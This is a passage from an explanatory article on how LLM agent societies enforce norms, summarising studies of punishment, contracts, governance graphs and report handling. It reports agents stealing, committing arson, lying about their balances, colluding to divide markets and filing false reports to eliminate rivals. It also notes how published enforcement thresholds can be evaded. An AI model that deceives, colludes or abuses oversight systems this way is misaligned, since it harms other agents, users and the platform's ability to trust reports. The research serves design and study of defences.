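If m is small, the level of violation can stay low. Above a critical value of m, it can no longer stay low, and nearly all agents end up violating. The table gives the critical value for this rule and for agents that are more or less easily influenced.

| An agent violates after seeing | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 violations in 5 | 3% | Errors are enough | Errors are enough | Errors are enough |
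| 3 violations in 5 | 17% | 12% | 7% | Errors are enough |
| 4 violations in 5 | 40% | 37% | 33% | 25% |

Mistakes can weaken a norm as committed violators do, because other agents react to both in the same way. At a 20% error rate, agents that follow the majority of their recent partners abandon the norm even without any committed violators. Agents that give up only after four violations in five keep the norm unless about a quarter of the population consists of committed violators. When errors are common, it is safer to make agents slow to abandon a norm, although they then lose more to partners that exploit them.

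### Fifteen days in Emergence World

These experiments isolate one influence at a time. Akkil and colleagues let several influences act at once in five simulated towns, each with ten agents, for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but agents had tools that let them steal, punch each other and burn buildings. Agents could also vote on new rules and sanctions.

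The company behind the project published the crime counts in Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

| Model | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

The figures come from one representative run of each town. The researchers ran each configuration several times and report that the general pattern held even though the numbers varied. They chose these models partly for their low cost, so the results don't show how the same companies' best models would behave.

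The crime totals are also misleading unless we consider how long the agents survived. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes per day, but the Grok agents all died within days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes because they did little of anything, including what they needed to do to survive. In the mixed town, crime leveled off after seven agents died, so this doesn't show that the norms recovered.

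A population can follow the rules that are easy to monitor while breaking one that isn't. Claude's count of zero covers only theft, violence and arson. When Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against their account balances, they confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town where an agent asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town.

The mixed town attracted attention because Claude agents committed crimes there. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but the detailed results only weakly support this. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, fewer than the company's 352. One of the two Claude agents, called Kade, committed only three of these, and the other committed none.

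Kade's violations look more like retaliation than imitation. Flora, a Gemini agent, had repeatedly set fire to buildings, including Kade's home and the library. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora, citing the fires, and then stole from it twice. Kade had seen many crimes by then but hadn't copied them, and it never harmed anyone except Flora. The town's other Claude agent committed no recorded violations.

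The Grok town also shows how retaliation can escalate. Its first recorded punch led to another within a minute, and about an hour later one of the agents involved was robbed. These agents responded to mistreatment as tit-for-tat players do, but their responses were themselves violations that invited further retaliation.

Survival pressure is another possible cause. Agents needed credits to restore their energy and died if it ran out, so theft could keep them alive. Their prompts also stated that punching others could restore their influence, but warned that violence was a crime. All five towns had these incentives, yet the Claude and GPT-5-mini towns had almost no recorded crime. Survival pressure alone therefore can't explain the differences between models, although some models may respond to it more strongly. It also doesn't explain arson, which brought the arsonist no credits.

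Grok agents changed the most in the mixed town, where they committed violations in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in their own town. They may have imitated more compliant agents, or they may have had fewer attacks to retaliate against. Their roles may also have contributed, since the three Grok agents had only three of the ten roles and some roles encouraged confrontation more than others. To separate imitation from retaliation, researchers could let agents watch others commit crimes without becoming victims.

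Whatever the cause, Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the breakdown, or 91%. Removing them early would have prevented most of the recorded crime and the attacks that provoked Kade. The agents could remove a member by vote, but a proposal needed the support of 70% of them, and the accused could vote. According to Emergence AI, the town did vote to remove Mira, and Mira cast the deciding vote.

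## Who enforces the norm and who pays for it

Each voter gives up almost nothing by voting to remove an agent like Mira. With most other sanctions, the enforcer loses money, time or a trade, while the whole population benefits when violators start to comply. An agent can therefore follow the norm and leave the punishing to others. Economists call this second-order free-riding, to distinguish it from breaking the norm itself.

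### Why the burden grows with the number of violators

Suppose that 100 agents share a norm and that punishing one violator costs 1, the payoff from a round of mutual cooperation. Half of the compliant agents are willing to punish, and they split the work equally. With V violators, each punisher pays

V / (0.5 × (100 − V))

per round. That is 0.02 with one violator, 0.5 with 20 and 2 with 50. The cost rises faster than the number of violators because each agent that stops complying adds a case and may also remove a punisher. If half of the 40 punishers quit when there are 20 violators, the others pay 1 each instead of 0.5, so they have more reason to quit too.

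Compliant agents that never punish always earn more than punishers in this example. If agents copy whoever earns most, punishers gradually disappear, and violations then go unpunished.

Second-order free-riders are easier to find when violations are frequent, but by then punishing takes a lot of resources. When everyone contributes to a public good, nobody can tell those who would punish from those who wouldn't, as Perc (2012) points out in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*.

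### Axelrod's norms game and metanorms

Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986 with 20 players, each with levels of boldness and vengefulness between 0 and 1. In each generation, a player had four opportunities to defect. Each opportunity came with a random chance of being seen, and the player defected if its boldness exceeded that chance. A defector gained 3 points, and every other player lost 1. A player that saw a defection punished it with a probability equal to its vengefulness. The punisher lost 2 points and the defector lost 9. Players with high scores had more offspring.

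If all players have boldness b, each sees an average of 38b² defections per generation. This number grows with the square of b because bolder players defect more often and also defect when they are more likely to be seen. Each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 2, so a player that punishes every defection it sees loses 76b² per generation, which is about 1.6 at a boldness of 1/7 and 56 at 6/7.

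In Axelrod's simulations, vengeful players first drove boldness down. Vengefulness then declined because punishing others lowered a player's own payoff and brought no direct benefit. With little punishment left, boldness rose again, and the norm often collapsed.

Axelrod's solution was a metanorm, a rule that members must also punish anyone who fails to punish a violator. A player who punishes a defection loses 2 points. If each of the 18 other onlookers has a 25% chance of noticing a failure to punish, and punishes one in seven of the failures they notice, a player who ignores the defection can expect to lose more, about 5.8 points. With the metanorm, the norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs.

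José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in 2005 and found that they could get the opposite result by running the simulation for longer, slightly changing some parameters, or replacing some of its arbitrary assumptions.

The metanorm also depends on Axelrod's assumption that each player has a single level of vengefulness, which governs how it treats both defectors and players that fail to punish them. If these two responses could vary separately, players could increase their payoffs by punishing defectors but not players that fail to punish, and the free-rider problem would return in the enforcement of the metanorm.

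Metanorms also create a lot of work when violations are common. If 100 agents see every action and five of them violate a norm, there are 495 decisions about whether to punish. Each decision has 98 possible witnesses, which makes 48,510 potential checks in one round. A platform could avoid most of this work by assigning each violation to one agent. Everyone would then know who should respond, and only one decision per violation would need checking.

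Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested related strategies from a model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Eight LLM agents ate out in groups that split the bill, so each had an incentive to order the expensive meal. Some agents always cooperated but never punished, while "moralists" punished both defectors and agents who didn't punish defectors. Agents could switch to the strategy of a higher-earning agent. Punishment reinforced cooperation across different starting mixes of strategies. However, the prompts told each agent which strategy to follow, so this preliminary study doesn't show whether LLM agents would give up earnings to punish others without being told to.

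### Punishment by peers or by a standing institution

Instead of punishing violators individually, agents can pay into a common fund for punishment before anyone has broken the norm. Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 2010 model. According to Perc, they found that pooled punishment can outcompete peer punishment if the institution that runs the fund also punishes agents that don't pay. Because payments are due in advance, the institution can identify these agents even when nobody is violating the norm.

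The table extends the example with 100 agents. It compares the cost to each peer punisher with what a fund could achieve from a tax of 0.25 per agent, if each case costs the fund 1.

| Violators | Cost to each peer punisher | Violators punished if only compliant agents pay the tax | Violators punished if everyone pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | All | All |
| 10 | 0.22 | All | All |
| 20 | 0.50 | All | All |
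| 50 | 2.00 | 25% | 50% |
| 80 | 8.00 | 6% | 31% |

Peer punishment is much cheaper when violations are rare. With one violator, the tax raises about 25 for a case that costs only 1 to handle, although a tax that is lower when there are fewer defectors, like the one Couto and colleagues studied, would reduce this waste. With 50 violators, peers would have to pay more than they earn from cooperating, while each taxpayer still owes only 0.25. The institution then punishes fewer violators than it should, but it keeps operating.

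This advantage depends on making agents pay. In Perc's simulations, agents on a lattice either contributed to a public good and paid a tax, contributed without paying the tax, or did neither. The institution fined agents that did neither, and fined contributors that skipped the tax a fraction of that amount. Contributors that paid the tax did better than those that skipped it only if the smaller fine was larger than the tax. With a tax of 1 and the smaller fine set at half the full fine, contributors that skipped the tax completely replaced those that paid it when the full fine was 1.99, and the reverse happened when it was 2.01.

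Once the non-payers were gone, the fund could stay in balance under suitable conditions with up to half of the population defecting. It never stayed in balance where non-payers survived, because they had displaced the agents that financed it. The model assumes that institutions keep fining everyone even when the fund is in deficit, which works in the institutions' favor.

A platform for AI agents could fund enforcement with a fee on every transaction, so that violators pay too. It could also fund enforcement from fines. If each fine covers the cost of a case, the budget grows with the number of violators, but the enforcer then has a financial interest in finding agents guilty.

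### Whether LLM agents pay to punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven LLM agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

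If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, an agent that contributes nothing gains about 15.4 tokens compared with contributing everything. Six punishment tokens take away 18, so the other six agents can deter a single free-rider by spending one token each. With three free-riders, the four contributors would have to spend 4.5 tokens each to deter them all. With six, the last contributor would need 36 tokens but has only 20.

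The table compares the models with people in an earlier experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. The first four models are conventional, while o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
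| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The conventional models contributed 69% to 94% of their tokens, and the reasoning models contributed 27% to 63%. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning each come from a single run.

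People mostly punished, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. The conventional models did not need punishment because none of them free-rode, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define as contributing five tokens or fewer. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat frequent violators. The o1-mini agents free-rode in 69% of their decisions, but most of them had chosen the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish them.

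These models are now old, and the difference between the two types may not hold for newer ones. In later tests by Tewolde and colleagues, recent models defected in one-off dilemmas whether or not they used reasoning.

Other experiments also suggest that LLM agents make poor use of costly punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage to a public goods game did not increase cooperation at any model size. Agents that contributed more received more punishment. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it dealt out in the next, so the agents didn't retaliate as people do.

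LLM agents may also be reluctant to make punishment part of their rules. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), groups of six agents proposed rules and adopted them by majority vote. In 30 runs across three environments, no group proposed that members pay to punish each other. They preferred minimum contributions and administrative penalties, such as a 5% charge for contributing too little, but didn't say who would collect the penalties. An automated search for good rules found one that told agents to spend a token punishing anyone who contributed less than the maximum. In the public goods game, where the highest possible score was about 0.6, groups with rules from this search scored 0.472, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own.

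### Norms for a shared resource

The experiments above told agents how their choices affected their payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented at AAMAS 2026. Agents harvested a shared stock that regrew between rounds, and they had to work out from experience how much they could safely take. They could give up some of their payoff to punish others, learn from the results of higher-earning agents, and vote each round on a shared norm written in plain language. A population failed when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved.

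In simulations with simple rule-based agents, the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds. Cooperation then declined quickly, and the resource ran out sooner than in populations that kept punishment.

When the resource regrew quickly, populations of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted close to the maximum of 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o populations lasted about 30. To find out what sustained the norms, Gupta and colleagues removed social learning, voting or both. Populations with neither survived for 16 rounds on average, and those with only social learning for 18. Populations that started out selfish and had only voting survived for 38. Learning from successful neighbors can spread overharvesting, because an agent that takes too much does well until the stock collapses.

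Agreeing on a norm by vote took only two short prompts per agent per round, but individual agents still had to bear the burden of enforcing it. The researchers didn't remove punishment from the LLM populations, so their results don't show how much it contributed there.

### Voluntary sanctions and central governance in a marketplace

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared voluntary sanctions with central governance as the number of violators grew. Their 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. After every 50 rounds, the researchers added programmed cheaters, until they made up 16 of the 34 agents. The table gives the original agents' total utility over the rounds shown.

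| Mechanism | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes trades for agents that delegate to it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Central governance | A regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can warn each other | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
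| Contracts | Breaching a signed agreement costs 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a trust score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Filing a complaint costs 1 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Voluntary sanctions | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Central governance produced the most equal outcomes and kept utility steady as cheaters arrived, although it did only 7% better overall than communication alone. Voluntary sanctions performed worst, which Ng and Shen attribute to second-order free-riding and to the burden of sanctioning, which grows with the number of cheaters.

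The figures only partly support this explanation. Voluntary sanctions were already the worst mechanism in the first 50 rounds, before any cheaters arrived. After they arrived, utility fell by 29 under voluntary sanctions and by 35 under communication alone. If agents had simply left the sanctioning to others, the market should have performed about as well as it did without sanctions. The option to sanction may itself have done harm, since every unit spent on a sanction destroyed four in total and agents could target anyone anonymously. Each mechanism was run only once, so chance may also explain some of the differences.

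The comparison also leaves out the cost of the regulator and the mediator, which nobody paid for, although agents did pay for the sanctions they imposed and the complaints they filed. A tax of more than about 0.4 per agent per round to fund the regulator would have eliminated the regulator's advantage over communication alone.

### Governance graphs

The regulator in this marketplace was adapted from the governance graph that Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) designed in *Institutional AI* to prevent collusion. A governance graph is a public list of the states an agent can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The main states are active, warning, fined and suspended. Agents can return to active status when a penalty expires, when the evidence clears them, or when they earn credits for good conduct.

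Two programs run the graph. The Oracle searches public data for signs of a violation and opens a case. The Controller checks that the graph allows the proposed change of state, applies the penalty and adds an entry to a log that nobody can edit. The Controller can't apply a penalty that isn't in the graph, and it doesn't change the agents' decisions directly.

To deter collusion, the designers require the expected penalty to be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding for one round. If that profit is 10 and the chance of a penalty is 50%, the penalty must be at least 20. Penalties can be much lighter when detection is quick. If a firm can collude for five rounds before facing that 50% chance, it gains 50, so the penalty would have to be at least 100.

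Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the graph in a market where two LLM agents decided how much of two products to make. Earlier research had found that such agents tend to divide the market, each taking over one product. The researchers rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) and ran each condition 90 times, with six combinations of models. Without governance, the average rating was 3.1, and 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. With the graph, the average fell to 1.8, and severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. Merely telling the agents not to collude did not reliably reduce collusion.

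The graph reduced collusion but did not end it, since an average of 1.8 is still close to the level the researchers call moderate. Each round, agents under the graph also received a notice with their current status, the penalties they faced and how to recover. The improvement may have come partly from these reminders and partly from the penalties themselves.

A central system can also impose sanctions that peers cannot. Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting how far ahead a colluding agent can plan or cutting off its access to shared memory, which only a platform or the agent's operator can do.

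### CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues compared punishment-based mechanisms with two that make agreements binding in advance. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played each other in four dilemmas, with instructions to maximize their own points.

Two of the dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the seller who named it and minus $2 for the other, so each wants to undercut the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest a further $4 with a second player, who multiplies the money by four and decides whether to share the proceeds.

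The table gives average payoffs as a share of the possible gain, where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | What players can do | Share of the gain | Share after models compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Play once | 7% | 2% |
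| Reputation, including partners' partners | See a new partner's history and the histories of those it met | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation | See a new partner's own history | 32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | Play the same partner again | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | Let a neutral program choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Agree on payments that depend on what each player does | 80% | 100% |

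Tewolde and colleagues use versions of grim trigger to prove that all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, but note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under each. The differences in the table therefore come from how well the models identified the cooperative outcome and relied on it.

Reputation did worst partly because the models cooperated less often with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. They also did worse when given more information about past interactions. Under repetition, the game continued after each round with probability 0.8, and players saw the last three rounds.

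A mediator can make cooperation safe in a single round if it cooperates for both players when both delegate to it, and defects for a player that delegates alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1, a player whose partner delegates gets 1 by delegating too and at most 0 otherwise. If the partner defects directly, delegating yields 0, the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than playing directly and is sometimes better. Delegating also prevents honest mistakes in carrying out the agreed action, since the mediator acts for both players.

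Each player proposed a mediator or a contract, and the group voted to choose one, so only one proposal had to be competent for the arrangement to work. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made full cooperation at least as good as any alternative for each player, whatever the others did. Contracts did better than mediators on average, largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't use the winning mediator even when it would have helped them.

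### Why contracts depend less on later punishment

A contract could require anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma to pay the other player 1.5. With g = l = 1, a lone defector would then get 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 2, and its partner would get −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 instead of −1. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the partner does, since it earns 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 instead of 0 against a defector. In general, the payment must be larger than both g and l for this to hold.

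The players don't need to meet again or keep records, and nobody has to decide whether to punish, so the contract removes second-order free-riding at the moment of enforcement. It also makes mistakes much less damaging, because the payment compensates the victim and both players can go on cooperating. If each player errs 5% of the time over 100 rounds, they earn 95 points each on average under this contract, compared with 8.9 under grim trigger in the earlier example with the same payoffs, error rate and average length.

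These benefits depend on someone who can see what each player did and make violators pay. In CoopEval, the game software did both perfectly and for free. A real platform would need a monitor and would have to hold the payment in advance, since an agent with no money could sign a contract and then be unable to pay. The parties must also value the payment in roughly the same way. This works for money or computing credits, but may not for harm such as leaked data.

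An imperfect monitor requires larger payments. If it detects a share q of violations and wrongly flags a share f of compliant acts, the payment t must satisfy

(q − f)t > g and (q − f)t > l.

With g = l = 1, the payment must be above 1.25 if the monitor detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant acts. If it wrongly flags 40% of compliant acts, the payment must be above 2, and honest agents often pay for violations they didn't commit. Their partners profit from these errors and so have a reason to make false claims.

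A committed violator can also refuse to sign. Others can protect themselves by refusing to deal with any agent that hasn't signed, without first identifying it as a violator. This doesn't help with a shared resource that the violator can use without anyone's agreement.

Contracts did much worse in Ng and Shen's marketplace, where they ranked below communication alone. In CoopEval, one vote settled the terms for everyone, whereas traders in the marketplace had to negotiate and sign each agreement separately. Agents refused many proposals or let them expire, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without contracts. Agents breached 21% of the 3,330 contracts that came due. A platform that wants the benefits CoopEval found should probably offer standard terms that apply automatically to every transaction.

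### When a central enforcer fails or serves the wrong interests

Mediators, contracts and governance graphs move enforcement from the agents to a central system. A position paper for ICML 2026, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, argues that researchers should test models together with the institutions that govern them, because individually well-aligned agents can still cause harm as a group. It treats shared tools and limited computing resources as artificial commons, where agents can overuse resources or set off cascades of punishment. The paper focuses on sanctions but doesn't call for more punishment, and it distinguishes sanctions from the institutional functions that make them understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible.

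A central rule can fail because conditions change. Niranjani and colleagues took the rules that had worked best when the common pot grew by a factor of 1.5 and applied them when the factor was 0.75. Each contributed token lost a quarter of its value, but the rules still required agents to contribute everything and punish those who didn't. Groups under these rules scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 for groups with no rules and 0.536 for groups that wrote their own. The researchers suggest starting with rules from an automated search and letting agents amend them. Punishment makes a bad rule harder to escape, so an enforcer should check regularly that compliance still benefits the group.

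Publishing the rules also shows violators how much they can cheat without being punished. The marketplace regulator acted when, over five rounds, an agent cheated in more than 40% of its trades or cheated the same partner at least three times. An agent that cheated in two of every five trades and spread them among different partners would avoid both triggers. Random audits or hidden review periods could reduce this problem but would make enforcement somewhat less transparent.

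Capture is harder to prevent. An enforcer is a more attractive target for bribery or manipulation when violations are common and penalties are heavy. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 40 and capacity for 20 cases per round, violators would together pay an enforcer up to 800 per round to ignore them. With only two violations per round, they would pay at most 80. Peers are harder to capture because a violator would have to bribe or manipulate many of them separately, unless one operator controls most of them.

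The log in a governance graph lets outsiders check whether the enforcer followed its own rules, but it doesn't prevent a powerful operator from writing rules in its own favor. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that people with legitimate authority should keep control over the goals of such institutions and the risks they accept. A platform can put this into practice by requiring human approval for changes to the rules, giving several independent parties access to the log, and paying for enforcement with a fixed fee, so that the enforcer doesn't earn more by convicting more agents.

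## False reports and enforcement that agents can abuse

Most enforcement designs rely on agents to report what others do, and an agent can use a report to expose a violator or to get rid of a competitor. If an enforcer acts on false accusations, a violator can abuse it without bribing it. Ye and Steinhardt measured how LLM agents used reporting in their simulations, then compared five ways of handling reports.

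### Three environments with non-compliant agents

In the social media environment, each agent advertised a product, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they liked best. In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answered the same request, and a panel of five simulated users picked the winner. In the fishery, each agent could take up to 100 fish per round from a lake that started with 3,000. If the stock fell below 100, the fishery collapsed and no agent earned anything more.

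The first two environments had 16 to 64 agents, and the fishery had 4 to 20. Simulations ran for up to 15 rounds, and half the agents in each population were non-compliant. Some of these were the models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code. The others were prompted to win at all costs, and two versions of the prompt also hinted at or openly recommended abusing the reporting system.

Any agent could report any other and give a reason. The prompt told agents that they all shared responsibility for reporting violations, and that a report might get its target banned. Agents later saw who had been banned, but not who had made the report or whether anyone had checked it.

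### False reports without training

At first, a single report removed its target. In the social media and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned non-compliant agents filed a much larger share of false reports than compliant agents did. As a result, compliant agents disappeared almost as fast as violators.

The fine-tuning data contained nothing about reporting, but some agents still wrote that they had a competitive motive. One reported a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Ye and Steinhardt found the same behaviour in a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. False reports increased when they raised the number of fine-tuning examples from 10,000 to 20,000, but not when they added more competitors.

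In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents reported mostly accurately. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to competitors being interchangeable in the other two environments, where removing any of them frees up votes or wins. In the fishery, an agent gains most by removing whoever takes the most fish. The lake regrows by at most 225 fish per round, so one agent that takes 100 uses almost half of the largest sustainable catch. The most profitable target is therefore usually a real violator.

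Despite this incentive, agents with the aggressive prompts filed false reports in the fishery far more often than the fine-tuned agents did. With the mildest of these prompts, the simulations broke down within three rounds because most agents had been removed. A platform therefore can't rely on self-interest to keep reports honest, even where violations directly harm the agents that report them.

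In early trials of the experiment, chatbot agents rarely thought about reporting, so the researchers added a line asking them to consider both their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had violated a norm. Every agent saw this line, but it may have suggested a connection between reporting and winning, which affects how far the results can be trusted.

Some of the reports counted as false were probably accurate, because a report counted as false if the judge had not flagged its target, and the judge missed some violations. When a stronger judge reviewed a sample of the agents that the first one had cleared, it found violations by 13% of them in the social media environment, 28% in the chatbot environment and 37% in the fishery.

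### Checking reports and removing false reporters

The simplest fix is to check each report before acting on it. In the Checked version, a small language model read the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason, and removed the target only if it found a clear violation. This stops many false accusations, but the work grows with the number of reports, so too many could use up the platform's enforcement capacity.

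A false reporter loses nothing and can try again. Suppose the checker wrongly upholds 10% of false reports and its errors are independent. A compliant agent that a rival reports in each of 15 rounds then has a 79% chance of being removed.

The third version, Backfire, removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report. This eliminates persistent false reporters, but also agents that make an honest mistake. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of accurate reports, an agent that files one accurate report per round has a 21% chance of surviving 15 rounds. Agents that understood this risk would have good reason to leave reporting to others, which is second-order free-riding again. The agents in the simulations may not have understood it, because the standard instructions mentioned only the risk to the target.

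### Weighting reports by reputation

The last two versions keep a record of how reliable each reporter has been. In RepVote, an agent with v upheld reports and f rejected ones has the reputation

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A newcomer's reputation therefore starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. The checker examines the target only when this score reaches 2/3. The score then returns to zero, and the reputations of everyone who reported the target go up or down. One report from a newcomer triggers a check, but an agent with a lower reputation needs others to report the target too or has to report it again.

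This avoids the work of checking reports from known abusers. However, an agent can repair its reputation by mixing accurate reports with false ones, and can keep it at 2/3 or higher while a third of its reports are false.

Counting each rejected report k times makes this harder:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + kf).

With k = 3, an agent can still file one false report in seven without falling below 2/3. EscRepVote, the fifth version, therefore makes each rejected report count for more than the one before. The first counts k times, the second 2k times, and so on:

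(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)) = (2 + v) / (3 + v + kf(f + 1)/2).

The table shows the reputations that these formulas give for k = 3.

| Upheld reports | Rejected reports | Equal weights | Rejected reports count three times | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

An agent with four valid and four false reports keeps most of its influence under equal weights. With escalation, it takes five reports from agents like it to trigger a check. An agent that files 300 reports and wants to stay at or above 2/3 can include 100 false ones under equal weights, 42 when rejected reports count three times, and nine with escalation.

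Neither reputation system removes an agent for false reporting. The agent keeps competing and earning, but its accusations carry less weight. In the simulations, agents also never saw their reputations, so the systems could limit the damage from false reports but had little chance to deter them.

### How the five mechanisms performed

Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism removed. They turned these into a score where 1 is no better than removing agents at random and higher is better. The table gives averages over eight runs, plus each mechanism's lowest and mean scores across the 12 settings.

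| Environment and type of non-compliant agent | Remove on any report | Check first | Remove false reporters | Weight by reputation | Escalating reputation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media: fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media: aggressive prompt | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media: hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media: told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
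| Chatbot: fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot: aggressive prompt | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot: hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot: told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery: fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery: aggressive prompt | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery: hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
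| Fishery: told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Lowest score | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| Mean score | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The escalating version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and missed second place in the other by 0.01. It used less computation for checking than Checked in eight settings, but 71% more in another.

Removing false reporters gave the highest mean and did best in five settings, all with agents whose prompts encouraged them to abuse reports. These agents filed so many false reports that the rule soon removed them. Against fine-tuned chatbot agents, the same rule did worse than random removal because it also removed compliant agents whose reports the checker rejected. A designer who knows that abusers will be blatant might prefer to remove false reporters, but the escalating version is safer when the abusers' behaviour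 is uncertain.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In a separate test of the escalating version, with four runs per setting, one score rose from 3.13 to 6.61 when k increased from 3 to 5, then fell to 3.64 when k increased to 7. Ye and Steinhardt attribute such jumps to variation between runs.

The scores are also not very informative about populations where honest violations are common, because an agent counted as a violator for the whole run if the judge found a single violation. If compliant agents slipped in 5% of rounds, about 54% of them would violate a norm at least once in 15 rounds, and a mechanism would get credit for removing them.

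### When honest reporters often make mistakes

Ye and Steinhardt proved that under the escalating formula, the reputation of any agent with a steady rate of false reports eventually falls to zero. They present this as protection against abusers, but it also applies to an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes. The table shows what the formulas imply for an honest agent whose reports are wrong 10% of the time, with a half-dishonest agent for comparison.

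| Reports checked so far | Honest agent, equal weights | Honest agent, rejected reports count three times | Honest agent, escalating | Agent with 50% false reports, escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

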